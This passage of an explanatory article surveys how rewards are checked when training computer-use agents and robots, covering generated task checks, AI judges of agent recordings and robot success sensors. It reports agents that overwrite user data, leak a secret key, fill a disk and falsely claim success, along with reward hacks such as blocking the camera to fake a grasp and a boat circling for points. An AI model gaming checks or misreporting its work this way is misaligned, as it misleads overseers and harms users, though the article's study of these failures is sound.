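Requiring a score of 0 for the starting state removes a serious fault that Shi and colleagues had found in weak checks, which gave more than 80% to a blank template or an unedited file. But the conditions test the check on only two states, and most mistakes lead to some other state. The calendar check above would meet every condition, because it gives 0 to the original calendar and 1 to the correct one, and its code contains no forbidden shortcut. Yet it still passes the agent that overwrites the meeting. Scale's corrupted documents exposed the same weakness in checks that had worked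 perfectly on the reference answers.

Wang and colleagues therefore added two filters. First, several AI models reviewed and voted on each task, which removed about 3,100 tasks. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the rest, and the system compared the checking program's scores with the verdicts of an AI judge that looked at the final screenshot. If the two kept disagreeing, the system sent the program back for revision. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks, mostly because the model could never solve them or solved them too easily.

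The second filter can reveal a fault only if one of the attempts triggers it and the result is visible on the screen. A screenshot of the overwritten calendar would show a flight at 08:15 and an empty noon slot. Without the original calendar, a judge would have no evidence that anything had been overwritten.

Wang and colleagues report 32,122 finished tasks on their project page, ten more than in their paper. The tasks use 110 environments: 16 desktop programs and 94 mock web applications that AI models also wrote. One model planned each mock application, another programmed it, and a third clicked through every element and reported what didn't work. The mock applications give engineers most of the conveniences of a closed world. A checking program can retrieve an application's starting data, its current data and the differences between them. It can also reset everything instantly, and many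 agents can practise on the same application without affecting one another.

### What the training gained, and what the mock applications leave out

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues used 10,858 of the tasks to train two versions of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. They first had the models imitate successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then applied reinforcement learning with the generated checks as the reward. They tested the trained models on OSWorld-Verified and on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, which they hadn't used in training.

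| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before and after | WebArena, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters) | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| Larger Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

The smaller model's improvement on OSWorld-Verified came from reinforcement learning, because after the imitation stage it scored about 53%, slightly below where it began. The generated checks must therefore be right often enough for the model to learn from them. Of the training sets of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest gave the best result, and performance with it had not levelled off.

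The gains on WebArena are much smaller, especially for the larger model. The training tasks follow OSWorld's format and include some of the same desktop programs, so OSWorld-Verified is a relatively favorable test. WebArena is probably a better guide to how well the skills carry over to unfamiliar software, although its websites are also copies of real ones. Wang and colleagues ran their largest experiments only once each because of the cost, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

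The mock applications have no login pages, and they replace payment processing and other outside connections with fixed responses. They also leave out network delays, limits on how often a visitor may load a page, and rare server failures. An agent can practise booking flights on a mock travel site thousands of times without encountering an expired login, a security code sent to the user's phone, or a payment page that freezes after the agent clicks "buy". The frozen page is particularly risky because an agent that simply tries again may buy two tickets.

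Wang and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their checks, which examine only the final state. An agent that deletes a folder and rebuilds it gets the same reward as one that makes a careful edit, provided the folder ends up the same. This is harmless in a mock application, but a real user could lose the files if the agent crashed after deleting the folder and before rebuilding it.

### Current scores and what they measure

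In the original study, people completed 72.36% of OSWorld's tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev. Agents have since passed the human score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of 7 August, ranks an agent from the Chinese company Intelligence Indeed first, at 90.2%. That agent could also run code. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, reached 86.0%. On the office tasks from Artificial Analysis, three models scored 98% in December 2026.

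These results show that the best agents can operate ordinary software well. But the comparison with people is inexact, because the human figure dates from before the tasks and checks were repaired. The tasks are also short, taking a person a median of about two minutes.

Both of the leading results come from a single run, which gives little evidence of whether an agent will succeed every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% on all ten attempts. Newer models may be more consistent. Someone who wants a flight booked would find it more useful to know how often an agent succeeds on every attempt, but leaderboards rarely report this.

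An agent can also pass the final check despite problems along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used AI judges to assess each subgoal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Some of the gap may come from agents reaching a good result in a way the annotators hadn't planned for, and some from final checks that were too lenient.

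Longer tasks are much harder to complete in full. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 long tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints each. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with 54.8% of the available credit, but it passed every checkpoint in only 20.6% of tasks. It had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had raised the partial score to 77.9%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which doesn't list completion rates. Partial scores can be much higher than completion rates. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would complete the whole task only 44% of the time.

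*OSWorld 2.0* also checked some tasks for side effects and reported them separately. One agent uploaded a software project to the code-sharing site GitLab, along with a secret access key in one of the files. Another was editing audio on a machine with about 398 MB of free disk space. It noticed how little space was left, downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, and ended up filling the disk.

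## AI judges of computer-use recordings

A programmed check can't easily score attempts at an open-ended request such as "find me a nice hotel near the conference", and it can't score a recording of a past attempt, because there is no live machine left to inspect. In both cases, developers usually prompt a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to review the record of the attempt and decide whether the agent did the task.

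### From a recording to a reward

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a basic procedure to compare 27 AI judges of computer-use recordings. Each model received the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the agent's written reasoning and actions from every step. Under the prompt's rules, a detour didn't matter if the agent eventually completed the task, but a task that stayed blocked by a login wall counted as failed, as did an answer the agent never looked up, even if it was correct. The model then wrote a brief explanation and a verdict of success or failure, which a training program can turn into a reward of 1 or 0.

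A computer-use attempt is harder to judge than a written answer because it can run to a hundred steps, and the decisive evidence may be a few characters in one frame. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to report how well an image-captioning model performed. The abstract on its screen gave an improvement of 2.8%, but the agent reported 6.2%. In *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent, 2025), a judge passed an agent that had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters.

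The agent's own text can also mislead the judge. It records what the agent clicked and typed, which the judge needs, but also what the agent believes it achieved. When Sun and colleagues removed this text, the judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average, and 22.7% of their verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge received altered only 5–7% of verdicts, about as many as running the same judge twice with some randomness. Judges can therefore easily pass a failed attempt that ends with a confident claim of success. In the flight example, the agent might write "your flight is booked and in your calendar" while the payment page is still loading.

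Most of the useful information seems to be in the actions. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning but kept its list of actions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points.

### The Universal Verifier

Rosset's team at Microsoft Research, working with the company Browserbase, built a more elaborate judge called the Universal Verifier. It has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, and it splits the judgment into stages.

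The verifier begins by writing a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, from the instruction alone. An earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Rubrics written by models also tend to include requirements that nobody asked for. For a task about finding a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, one old rubric required ticket information and web links. The attempt failed with 5 points out of 9, but would have passed with 5 out of 6 without those extra requirements. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the verifier's total improvement.

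The criteria also have to be independent, so that the verifier doesn't deduct points for the same mistake more than once. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducted points for the wrong name but not for the net worth, which the agent had looked up correctly for the person it chose.

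Next, a model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the system keeps the few most relevant to each. In the flight example, it would keep the search results for "chose the cheapest refundable fare" and later screenshots for "added the flight to the calendar". A screenshot from the middle of a long attempt can therefore still count. The verifier then scores the attempt against the rubric twice, once from the agent's text and once with the selected screenshots. If the two results conflict, the agent may have made a false claim, and the verifier relies on the screenshots.

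The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

r = Σᵢ eᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here eᵢ is the number of points earned on criterion i and mᵢ is the maximum. The sums include only the criteria that apply. In one task, the agent had to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or report that no such flight existed. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that there were direct flights, and 1 of 4 for the seat price, so its process score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the verifier would have dropped the last criterion, and the same work would have scored 9/9.

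The agent also loses no points on the process score for failures it couldn't control, such as a sold-out flight, a CAPTCHA or a login page it has no password for. It does lose points for giving up after one try, choosing the wrong product or making things up.

A rubric can't list everything that might go wrong, so the judge checks separately for side effects, which are changes the user didn't request. For example, one agent was asked only to compare shipping costs for a truck part but put the part in the shopping cart. The judge lowers the process score in proportion to how serious the side effect is and almost always marks the outcome as a failure.

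The outcome verdict is a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If every refundable flight on 3 June is sold out and the agent reports this clearly, the process score can be 1 while the outcome is 0. Training on the outcome alone would penalise the agent for a lack of seats it could not control. If training used only the process score, the agent would get full reward without booking a ticket, so a great deal would depend on the verifier's judgment of what the agent could have avoided.

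### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two simpler judges. WebVoyager's judge takes the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge picks out the key requirements of the task, selects the most relevant screenshots and adds the list of actions. The researchers measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of attempts on which two raters agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels an attempt "success". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

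The internal set in the table has 140 attempts labelled by the team's own experts, and the Browserbase set has 106 labelled by outside annotators. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge marked as successful, and the miss rate is the share of successful attempts that it marked as failed.

| Judge | Internal set: kappa | False positives | Misses | Browserbase set: kappa | False positives | Misses |
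|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

These results probably overstate the Universal Verifier's accuracy. Its designer improved it over 32 experiments by measuring agreement on the internal set, so the 1% comes from attempts used in development. The Browserbase annotators labelled each attempt before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The kappa of 0.58 uses the later labels; with the earlier labels, it was 0.39. Two annotators working without the verdict agreed with each other at 0.57, so the team's claim that the verifier agrees with humans as well as they agree with each other holds only for labels made after the annotators saw its verdict.

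The Universal Verifier's low false-positive rate is also due less to its design than the team suggests. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while WebVoyager's judge used the older GPT-4o and WebJudge used o4-mini. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge's false-positive rate on the internal set fell from 22% to 7%, although its miss rate rose to 57%. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier's false-positive rate rose to 36%. Sun's team independently found GPT-5.2 to be the strictest of their 27 judges. The staged design did improve overall agreement whichever model ran it. With GPT-4o, its kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge.

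### How often a pass is right

A low false-positive rate matters most when successes are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed, which is plausible early in training. With its error rates from the internal set, WebJudge would pass 67 of the successes and 198 of the 900 failures, so only about 25% of its passes would be correct. The Universal Verifier would pass 68 successes and 9 failures, so about 88% of its passes would be correct.

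In general, if b is the share of attempts that succeed, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of passes that are right = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The two judges miss about the same number of successes, so nearly all of the difference comes from f. If half of the attempts succeed, the figures rise to 75% for WebJudge and 99% for the Universal Verifier. The same judge's rewards are therefore much less reliable for a weak agent, which has more to learn, than for a strong one.

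The 88% depends heavily on the verifier's error rates, however. With the error rates from the Browserbase set, it falls to 49%. The internal set also contains only about 60 failures, too few to tell a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 5% with any confidence. A rate of 5% would lower the 88% to 60%. For comparison, WebJudge with GPT-5.2 would reach about 41%.

Lenient judges also inflate published scores. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent using GPT-5 scored 90.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. The true figure may lie in between, since the Universal Verifier marks many successful attempts as failures.

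### The shared leniency towards unfinished tasks

For *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues collected new attempts on websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows computers, using agents built on four model families. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours and produced 1,019 labelled attempts, 43% of them successful.

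The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, close to the 90% that the researchers describe as a common requirement for training. On 284 hard cases that they selected, mostly attempts on which the human annotators had disagreed, its accuracy fell to 69.7% and the average judge's fell to 52%. A judge that rejected every attempt would have matched the best model's accuracy, since about 70% of the hard cases are failures, but it would have recognised none of the successes. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised about 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures. The judges date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

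In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent hadn't finished. This was the most common mistake for every judge. In the flight example, such a mistake would be to pass an agent that had bought the ticket but never saved the calendar entry. One open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, passed 98.5% of the hard failures. Overall, judges wrongly passed attempts about three times as often as they wrongly failed them. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one.

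Asking several judges doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among the top three was only about one point better than the best single judge. For 99% of the attempts, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict, but a majority vote provides no way to tell which judge that is.

*CUARewardBench* combined two open models and two prompts into three judges, and gave a verdict only if all three agreed, instead of taking a majority vote. On 272 labelled attempts, 89.8% of its passes and 93.3% of its fails were right, compared with 82.9% and 77.6% for the best single judge. However, the ensemble gave no verdict on about a third of the attempts and passed only 57% of the successful ones. The Youtu-Agent Team accepted this because developers can collect more attempts to replace the discarded ones, whereas wrong rewards damage training. They didn't test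 the method in training, though. If the judges tend to disagree about unusual solutions, discarding those attempts would remove some of the most useful examples.

Reliable judging is also expensive. A modest training run of 200 updates, with 256 attempts each, needs 51,200 verdicts. Sun and colleagues put the cost of these verdicts at about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5, using a judge that reads each attempt once. The Universal Verifier needed 65 model calls to judge a typical attempt with 47 screenshots, though a smaller model can make most of those calls.

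To reduce the cost, Sun's team trained an open judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, on nearly 100,000 judgments, keeping only attempts on which several strong judges agreed. They then trained it further on failures that looked like successes. It caught 57.6% of the hard failures, up from 14.1% for the model they started from. The same training run would cost about $68. OS-Shepherd-9B was 86.1% accurate on the full set, but trailed the best judge by more than nine points on the hard cases.

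### Judging from the video alone

One way to keep an agent's claims from misleading the judge is to leave them out. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExeVRM, a trained judge that receives only the instruction and a video made from one screenshot per step. It can score all agents the same way, whatever format they use for their reasoning and commands.

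Computer-use recordings are difficult to judge because they contain so much data, even though most of each screen stays the same from step to step. ExeVRM divides the frames into small patches and drops large uniform areas, such as an empty background. It also drops any patch that has barely changed from the last distinct one at the same position. This leaves room for sharper images, and together the two changes raised the larger model's accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%.

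Training a judge also requires failed attempts, but most public recordings show people or agents succeeding. Song and colleagues therefore took successful recordings and had GPT-5.2 write a plausible instruction that the recording did not fulfil. A recording of someone booking a flight to Boston might get the instruction "book a flight to Portland".

On the team's test of 789 recordings, the larger ExeVRM model was right 84.7% of the time, ahead of the best general model at 80.3%. But much of this lead comes from parts of the test where most failures are mismatched instructions of this kind. On real attempts by agents, it scored 82.5%, level with GPT-5.2 and slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro. Booking the wrong city is also a different failure from stopping just before payment, and *OSReward* suggests that judges most need to improve on unfinished attempts like the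 second.

### Verifiers that inspect the machine

Recordings can leave out evidence the judge needs. In one *CUARewardBench* task, an agent had to compress an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file's size. One line of code could check the size, but somebody would have to write it. An alternative is to give the judge access to the computer after the agent finishes and let it decide what to look up.

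*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) presents VAGEN, a verifier that starts with the evidence that takes the least work to gather. It first looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, after another model has removed the agent's plans and interpretations from the summary. If that isn't enough to reach a verdict, VAGEN retrieves earlier screenshots. If those aren't enough either, it runs commands on the machine or opens programs and clicks through them. For the flight request, it might open the calendar and search for 3 June, then look at the booking site's list of trips.

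The researchers tested VAGEN on attempts at the OSWorld tasks by a strong agent and a weak one. VAGEN agreed with human labels on 92.9% of the strong agent's attempts and 93.4% of the weak agent's. A judge that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but saw only the recording agreed on 84.7% and 85.3%. When VAGEN passed an attempt by the weak agent, it was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the recording-only judge.

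This accuracy also helped in training. The weak agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 22.4% of OSWorld tasks at the start and 34.3% after reinforcement learning on 6,000 synthetic tasks with VAGEN as the reward. The best of the other rewards, from an earlier verifier that also inspected the machine, raised it to 30.5%.

Inspection takes time, however. The strong agent took an average of 28.5 steps per attempt, and VAGEN needed an average of 17.4 steps to check each one. Without the tools for inspecting the machine, VAGEN needed only 6.4 steps, but its agreement with OSWorld's own checks fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

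VAGEN also relies on a capable model. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind CUA-GYM, tested VAGEN with a small open model with 4 billion parameters. VAGEN's verdicts matched the official checks on only 65.3% of the paper's OSWorld attempts. The paper also found that a bigger model wasn't enough by itself, because prompted models often chose poor checks or failed to stop at the right point. In one task, the agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict, although one slide without notes would have been enough to fail the attempt.

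Their system, also called VeriCUA, divides the work between a judge and a probe. The judge lists what must be true if the task is done and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any item is violated, the attempt fails. If some items are unresolved, the probe inspects the machine and reports back, for at most two rounds. The researchers trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct verdicts and a larger one if the judge reached them without the probe.

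With the 4-billion-parameter model, VeriCUA agreed with the official checks on an average of 74.1% of attempts across desktop, mobile and web tasks. GPT-5.4, with a few examples in its prompt, agreed on 68.7% and used about twice as many probe tokens (tokens are the units of text and image data that a model processes). On web tasks, VeriCUA agreed with the official checks on only 62.8% of attempts. Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the official checks.

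Using VeriCUA as the reward raised the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in four tries by 3.2 points, or nine tasks out of 280. On the 74 tasks that combined several programs and weren't part of the agent's training, the gain was 5.4 points, or four tasks.

VeriCUA can return "uncertain", but its training discourages this by giving an unresolved verdict the lowest reward. When VeriCUA trains an agent, an uncertain verdict counts as a failure, so an agent that did the task correctly but left no evidence the probe could find would get the same reward as one that did nothing. The unanimous ensemble in *CUARewardBench* would discard such a case.

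Inspection can also change the thing being checked. The probe might close a window with unsaved edits or dismiss a dialog box, which is why VeriCUA's training could use only one check per finished attempt. On a real airline's site, a wrong click could cancel the ticket.

### Scoring single steps

A judge can also score each step, which gives the training algorithm more to go on than a single verdict at the end. *CUARewardBench* defines a good step as one that makes eventual success more likely:

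P(success | after the step) > P(success | before the step)

A bad step makes success less likely, and the agent has to do extra work to recover. The annotators had to estimate the probability of success because nobody can observe it directly. They labelled 346 important steps, concentrating on good steps that weren't obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable. Some of the bad steps came from successful attempts and some of the good ones from failures, because an agent can recover from a mistake or make good progress before failing. A reward based only on the final result would reinforce the bad steps in a successful attempt along with the good ones.

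The judges were much worse at scoring steps than at scoring whole attempts. The best single judge had an accuracy of 67.9% and recognised only 44.5% of the bad steps. Requiring three judges to agree raised the share of "good" verdicts that were right to 81.7%, but left more than half of the steps without a verdict.

Part of the problem is how much of the attempt the judge sees. One of the prompts showed the attempt only up to the step in question, and judges using it tended to accept actions that looked sensible at the time but later ruined the task. For example, an agent looking for the cheapest flight might tick "nonstop only". The results page would look normal, and the mistake would become clear only if a later frame showed a cheaper connecting flight. A judge that waits for the full recording can see this evidence, but its score then comes too late for the agent to correct itself during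 the attempt.

### When people disagree

These accuracy figures all depend on human labels or on checks that people wrote, and people often disagree about whether an agent succeeded. In Rosset's study, two annotators who hadn't seen the verifier's verdict agreed on the outcome of 79.6% of attempts. They agreed 72.8% of the time about whether the agent had worked well. In *OSReward*, all three annotators agreed on 75% of attempts. The reviewers discarded about 10% of the pool because of remaining quality problems, and they found 18 wrong labels when they re-examined the candidates for the hard set.

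Some disagreement comes from missed evidence. One task asked for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator approved the attempt because the agent had set all the right filters, but changed the verdict after reading in the Universal Verifier's output that the same results included a cheaper car. Across the study, annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments after reading the verifier's reasons, 31 of them from success to failure.

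These changes make the verifier harder to evaluate. The verifier had rejected 62% of the attempts that annotators considered successful before they saw its reasons. If the annotators' first judgments were right, the verifier rejects most successful attempts. If the verifier was right, people, like the models, are too lenient towards attempts that look methodical, and their first judgments are a poor standard. The Porsche case supports the second explanation. But annotators who have just read a persuasive argument can no longer judge it independently, and an agent trained to satisfy a judge might also learn to produce persuasive arguments.

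Other disagreements would remain even if everyone noticed every detail. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table through Resy, and the agent books it through OpenTable. Only some users would be content with that. The Universal Verifier treats the booking as the user's main goal, so it passes the attempt unless the instruction rules out other sites.

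The research teams also define success differently. Suppose an agent buys the right item along with several unwanted ones. The Universal Verifier would fail the attempt, and so would *CUARewardBench*'s annotators, who count harmful side effects as failures. Under *OSReward*'s guidelines, the attempt could still count as a success, but the extra purchases would lower a separate score for how closely the agent's actions matched the request.

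## Sensing success on a physical robot

With no database of cups to query, a robot's reward has to come from measurements, so someone must choose the sensors, install them and decide which readings count as success. For the request to put the cups in the dishwasher, a thorough check would cover at least five things:

| What to measure | What a camera misses | What else could measure it |
|---|---|---|
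| Position: every cup is upside down in the rack | Cups behind other objects or a closed door | A second camera, or a tag on each cup |
| Grip: the fingers hold the cup firmly | Contact on the far side, which the hand itself blocks | Finger position, pressure pads |
| Breakage: no cup has a chip or crack | Hairline cracks, damage on the hidden side | A microphone, or a person who turns the cup over |
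| Spills: the table and floor are dry | Clear water on a pale surface | A thermal camera, if the liquid is warm |
| Force: the hand didn't squeeze or knock anything too hard | Nearly everything | Force sensors in the wrist or joints |

If nothing measures force, an arm can earn full reward for a crushing grip as long as today's cup survives it.

### Sensors fitted to one task

One early approach was to attach a sensor to the object. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016) describes two robot arms that learned to pull a door open with a hook. A motion sensor on the back of the door measured the door's orientation. The reward rose as the hook came closer to the handle and as the door came closer to its open position. The arms learned the task from scratch in about 2.5 hours, then opened the door in all 20 trials.

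But this sensor measured only one door. A household robot would need one on every door, drawer and lid, and the sensor would not detect whether the hook had scratched the paint. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) replaced the reading from a similar sensor with the output of a neural network that processed camera images, and kept the instrumented door only for comparison.

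When a robot has a force sensor, the designer has to decide how heavily the reward should penalize force. A door-opening reward in *Learning to Compose Hierarchical Object-Centric Controllers for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) subtracts 0.001 times the contact force at every step and adds a bonus of 100 for success. If the force is in newtons, an arm that pushes with 50 newtons for 100 steps loses only 5 points. That may be fine for a steel handle, but handling a wine glass would need a different penalty.

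Liquids are even harder to sense. In *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids*, Schenck and Fox (2016) wanted a robot to pour a requested amount of water into a mug or bowl. A scale under the container gave readings one or two seconds late, and the robot's arm lacked force sensors precise enough to weigh what it had poured. So they heated the water and filmed it with a thermal camera to label which parts of the image were water. They used these labels to train a network to find water in ordinary colour images, and a second network estimated the volume.

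The robot missed the target by 38 ml on average with three containers used in training. Schenck and Fox used the estimate to control the pour, without reinforcement learning, but a reward for pouring would need the same measurement. They needed the expensive camera only to produce the training labels, so the finished robot could work with cold water and an ordinary camera.

### A check that the robot can run itself

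In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) scored grasps by comparing pictures, without attaching anything to the objects. Seven robot arms practised picking assorted objects out of bins. After each attempt, the arm moved out of the camera's view and the system took a picture of the bin. The arm then opened its gripper over the bin, and the system took a second picture. An empty gripper would leave the bin unchanged, so if enough pixels differed, the system concluded that the arm had dropped an object and gave the attempt a reward of 1.

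This automatic check let the arms collect more than 580,000 grasps in about 800 robot hours. The trained policy succeeded in 96% of its attempts to pick up objects it had never encountered. The check made mistakes, particularly with small objects, which change few pixels. When the researchers examined 28 apparent failures of their best policy, three turned out to be successes. They reported no similar count for apparent successes, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

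The method works because dropping a plastic toy into a bin is harmless and also prepares the bin for the next attempt. A robot can't use it to check its grip on a teacup, because the cup could break when dropped.

### Success classifiers

A more general approach is to train a classifier, a network that takes a picture and estimates the probability that it shows a finished task. The user supplies example pictures instead of writing a rule. The classifier can also accept several different results, such as a book in any empty slot on a shelf.

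*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on a robot arm with three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. Each task came with 80 pictures of success. The simple version, in which the classifier is trained only in advance, had a success rate of 0% on all three tasks, because the policy can reach situations unlike any in the training pictures, and the classifier may wrongly score some of these as successes.

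Researchers tried two remedies. The first is to keep training the classifier while the robot practises, treating every picture from the robot's own attempts as an example of failure, although a few will show real successes. In the second, the system occasionally asks a person whether a picture shows success. It chooses the picture to which the classifier has given the highest probability of success since the last question, rather than one the classifier is more uncertain about, because reinforcement learning steers the robot towards high scores and a wrongly high score therefore does far more damage than a wrongly low one.

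| Method | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the robot's attempts as failures | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| With questions to a person | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| With both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each result comes from just ten trials. The combined method needed only 25 to 75 answers per task and one to four hours of practice. The researchers also tested a reward based only on the distance between the gripper and its target position. The arm moved straight to the target and earned its reward, but the cloth did not drape over the box.

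*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) trained one classifier to detect success on many tasks, including lifting a carrot and placing food on a plate. People showed it successes and near misses, such as food beside the plate. They filmed the two in pairs because if a person's hand appeared only in the successful examples, the classifier might learn to detect the hand instead. New lighting, a changed background or an unfamiliar arrangement of objects could still cause errors, so people kept labelling images during training. In total, they labelled about 5,000 images per task, or roughly 60,000 for the 12 tasks in the main experiment.

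A shared classifier can also score old recordings for new tasks. For example, if a robot trying to lift any object picks up a toy sausage, the recording counts as a success for "lift the sausage", and if it picks up a carrot, the recording is an informative failure for that task. A policy trained on 12,000 successful sausage lifts and 4,600 failures succeeded in 3% of attempts. The shared policy, trained on the same successes and many more failures from other tasks, succeeded in 39%.

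*MT-Opt* uses a success classifier that receives only the final image, so it restricts the classifier to tasks whose success can be determined from that image. This excludes, for example, a task that leaves cups behind a closed dishwasher door.

### A grasp that existed only on camera

People also make mistakes when they have only one camera view. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares pairs of short clips, and a reward model learns from the choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was trained with this method to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, and the evaluators approved because it appeared to be holding the object.

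OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. A second camera or pressure sensors in the fingers would also have revealed the gap between the hand and the object. The evaluators already knew what a grasp was, so more careful instructions probably wouldn't have helped much.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Even with a perfect success detector, a robot can have the same problem as the early web agents, which rarely succeeded by chance. A sparse reward comes only when the task is done, while a dense reward also comes for partial progress, such as moving the hand toward a cup. To get its first successes, *QT-Opt* collected data with a simple scripted routine that worked 15–30% of the time.

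Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, studied the problem with a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and press it onto another. An attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward only for stacked bricks, the arm learned nothing. The researchers then added smaller rewards:

- 0.125 when the fingers were close to the first brick
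- 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table
- 1 when the bricks were stacked

The arm now learned to pick up the first brick but not to stack it on the second. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as that brick approached the second. Under the best training conditions, the final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions.

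Popov and colleagues encountered several failures while designing this reward. In one, the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point, so the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. In another, the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began.

Holding the brick can earn more reward than trying to stack it. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left. If it keeps holding, it earns 0.25 per step, or 25 in total. If it tries to stack, suppose it earns nothing for 5 steps, then either succeeds and earns 1 for each of the other 95 steps, or drops the brick and earns nothing more. Trying earns more on average only if it succeeds more than about 26% of the time. A skilled arm should stack the bricks, but a beginner that succeeds in one attempt out of ten earns more by holding on,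 so it gets no practice at stacking.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already given a safe way to add such hints. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, training adds this term to the original reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

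Here γ is the discount rate. The term pays for an improvement in the potential and charges for a decline. Over two steps, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle state's potential cancels out, and the same happens over any number of steps. If the designer sets the potential to zero when the attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot can't change the state it started in, so the added term changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. The best policy under the original reward is therefore still the best.

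Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that if a robot returns to its starting state, the added rewards should sum to zero, ignoring discounting. A bonus of 0.25 for each pickup breaks this rule, because an arm that picks up and drops the brick ten times earns 2.5. A boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) exploited this kind of loop. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

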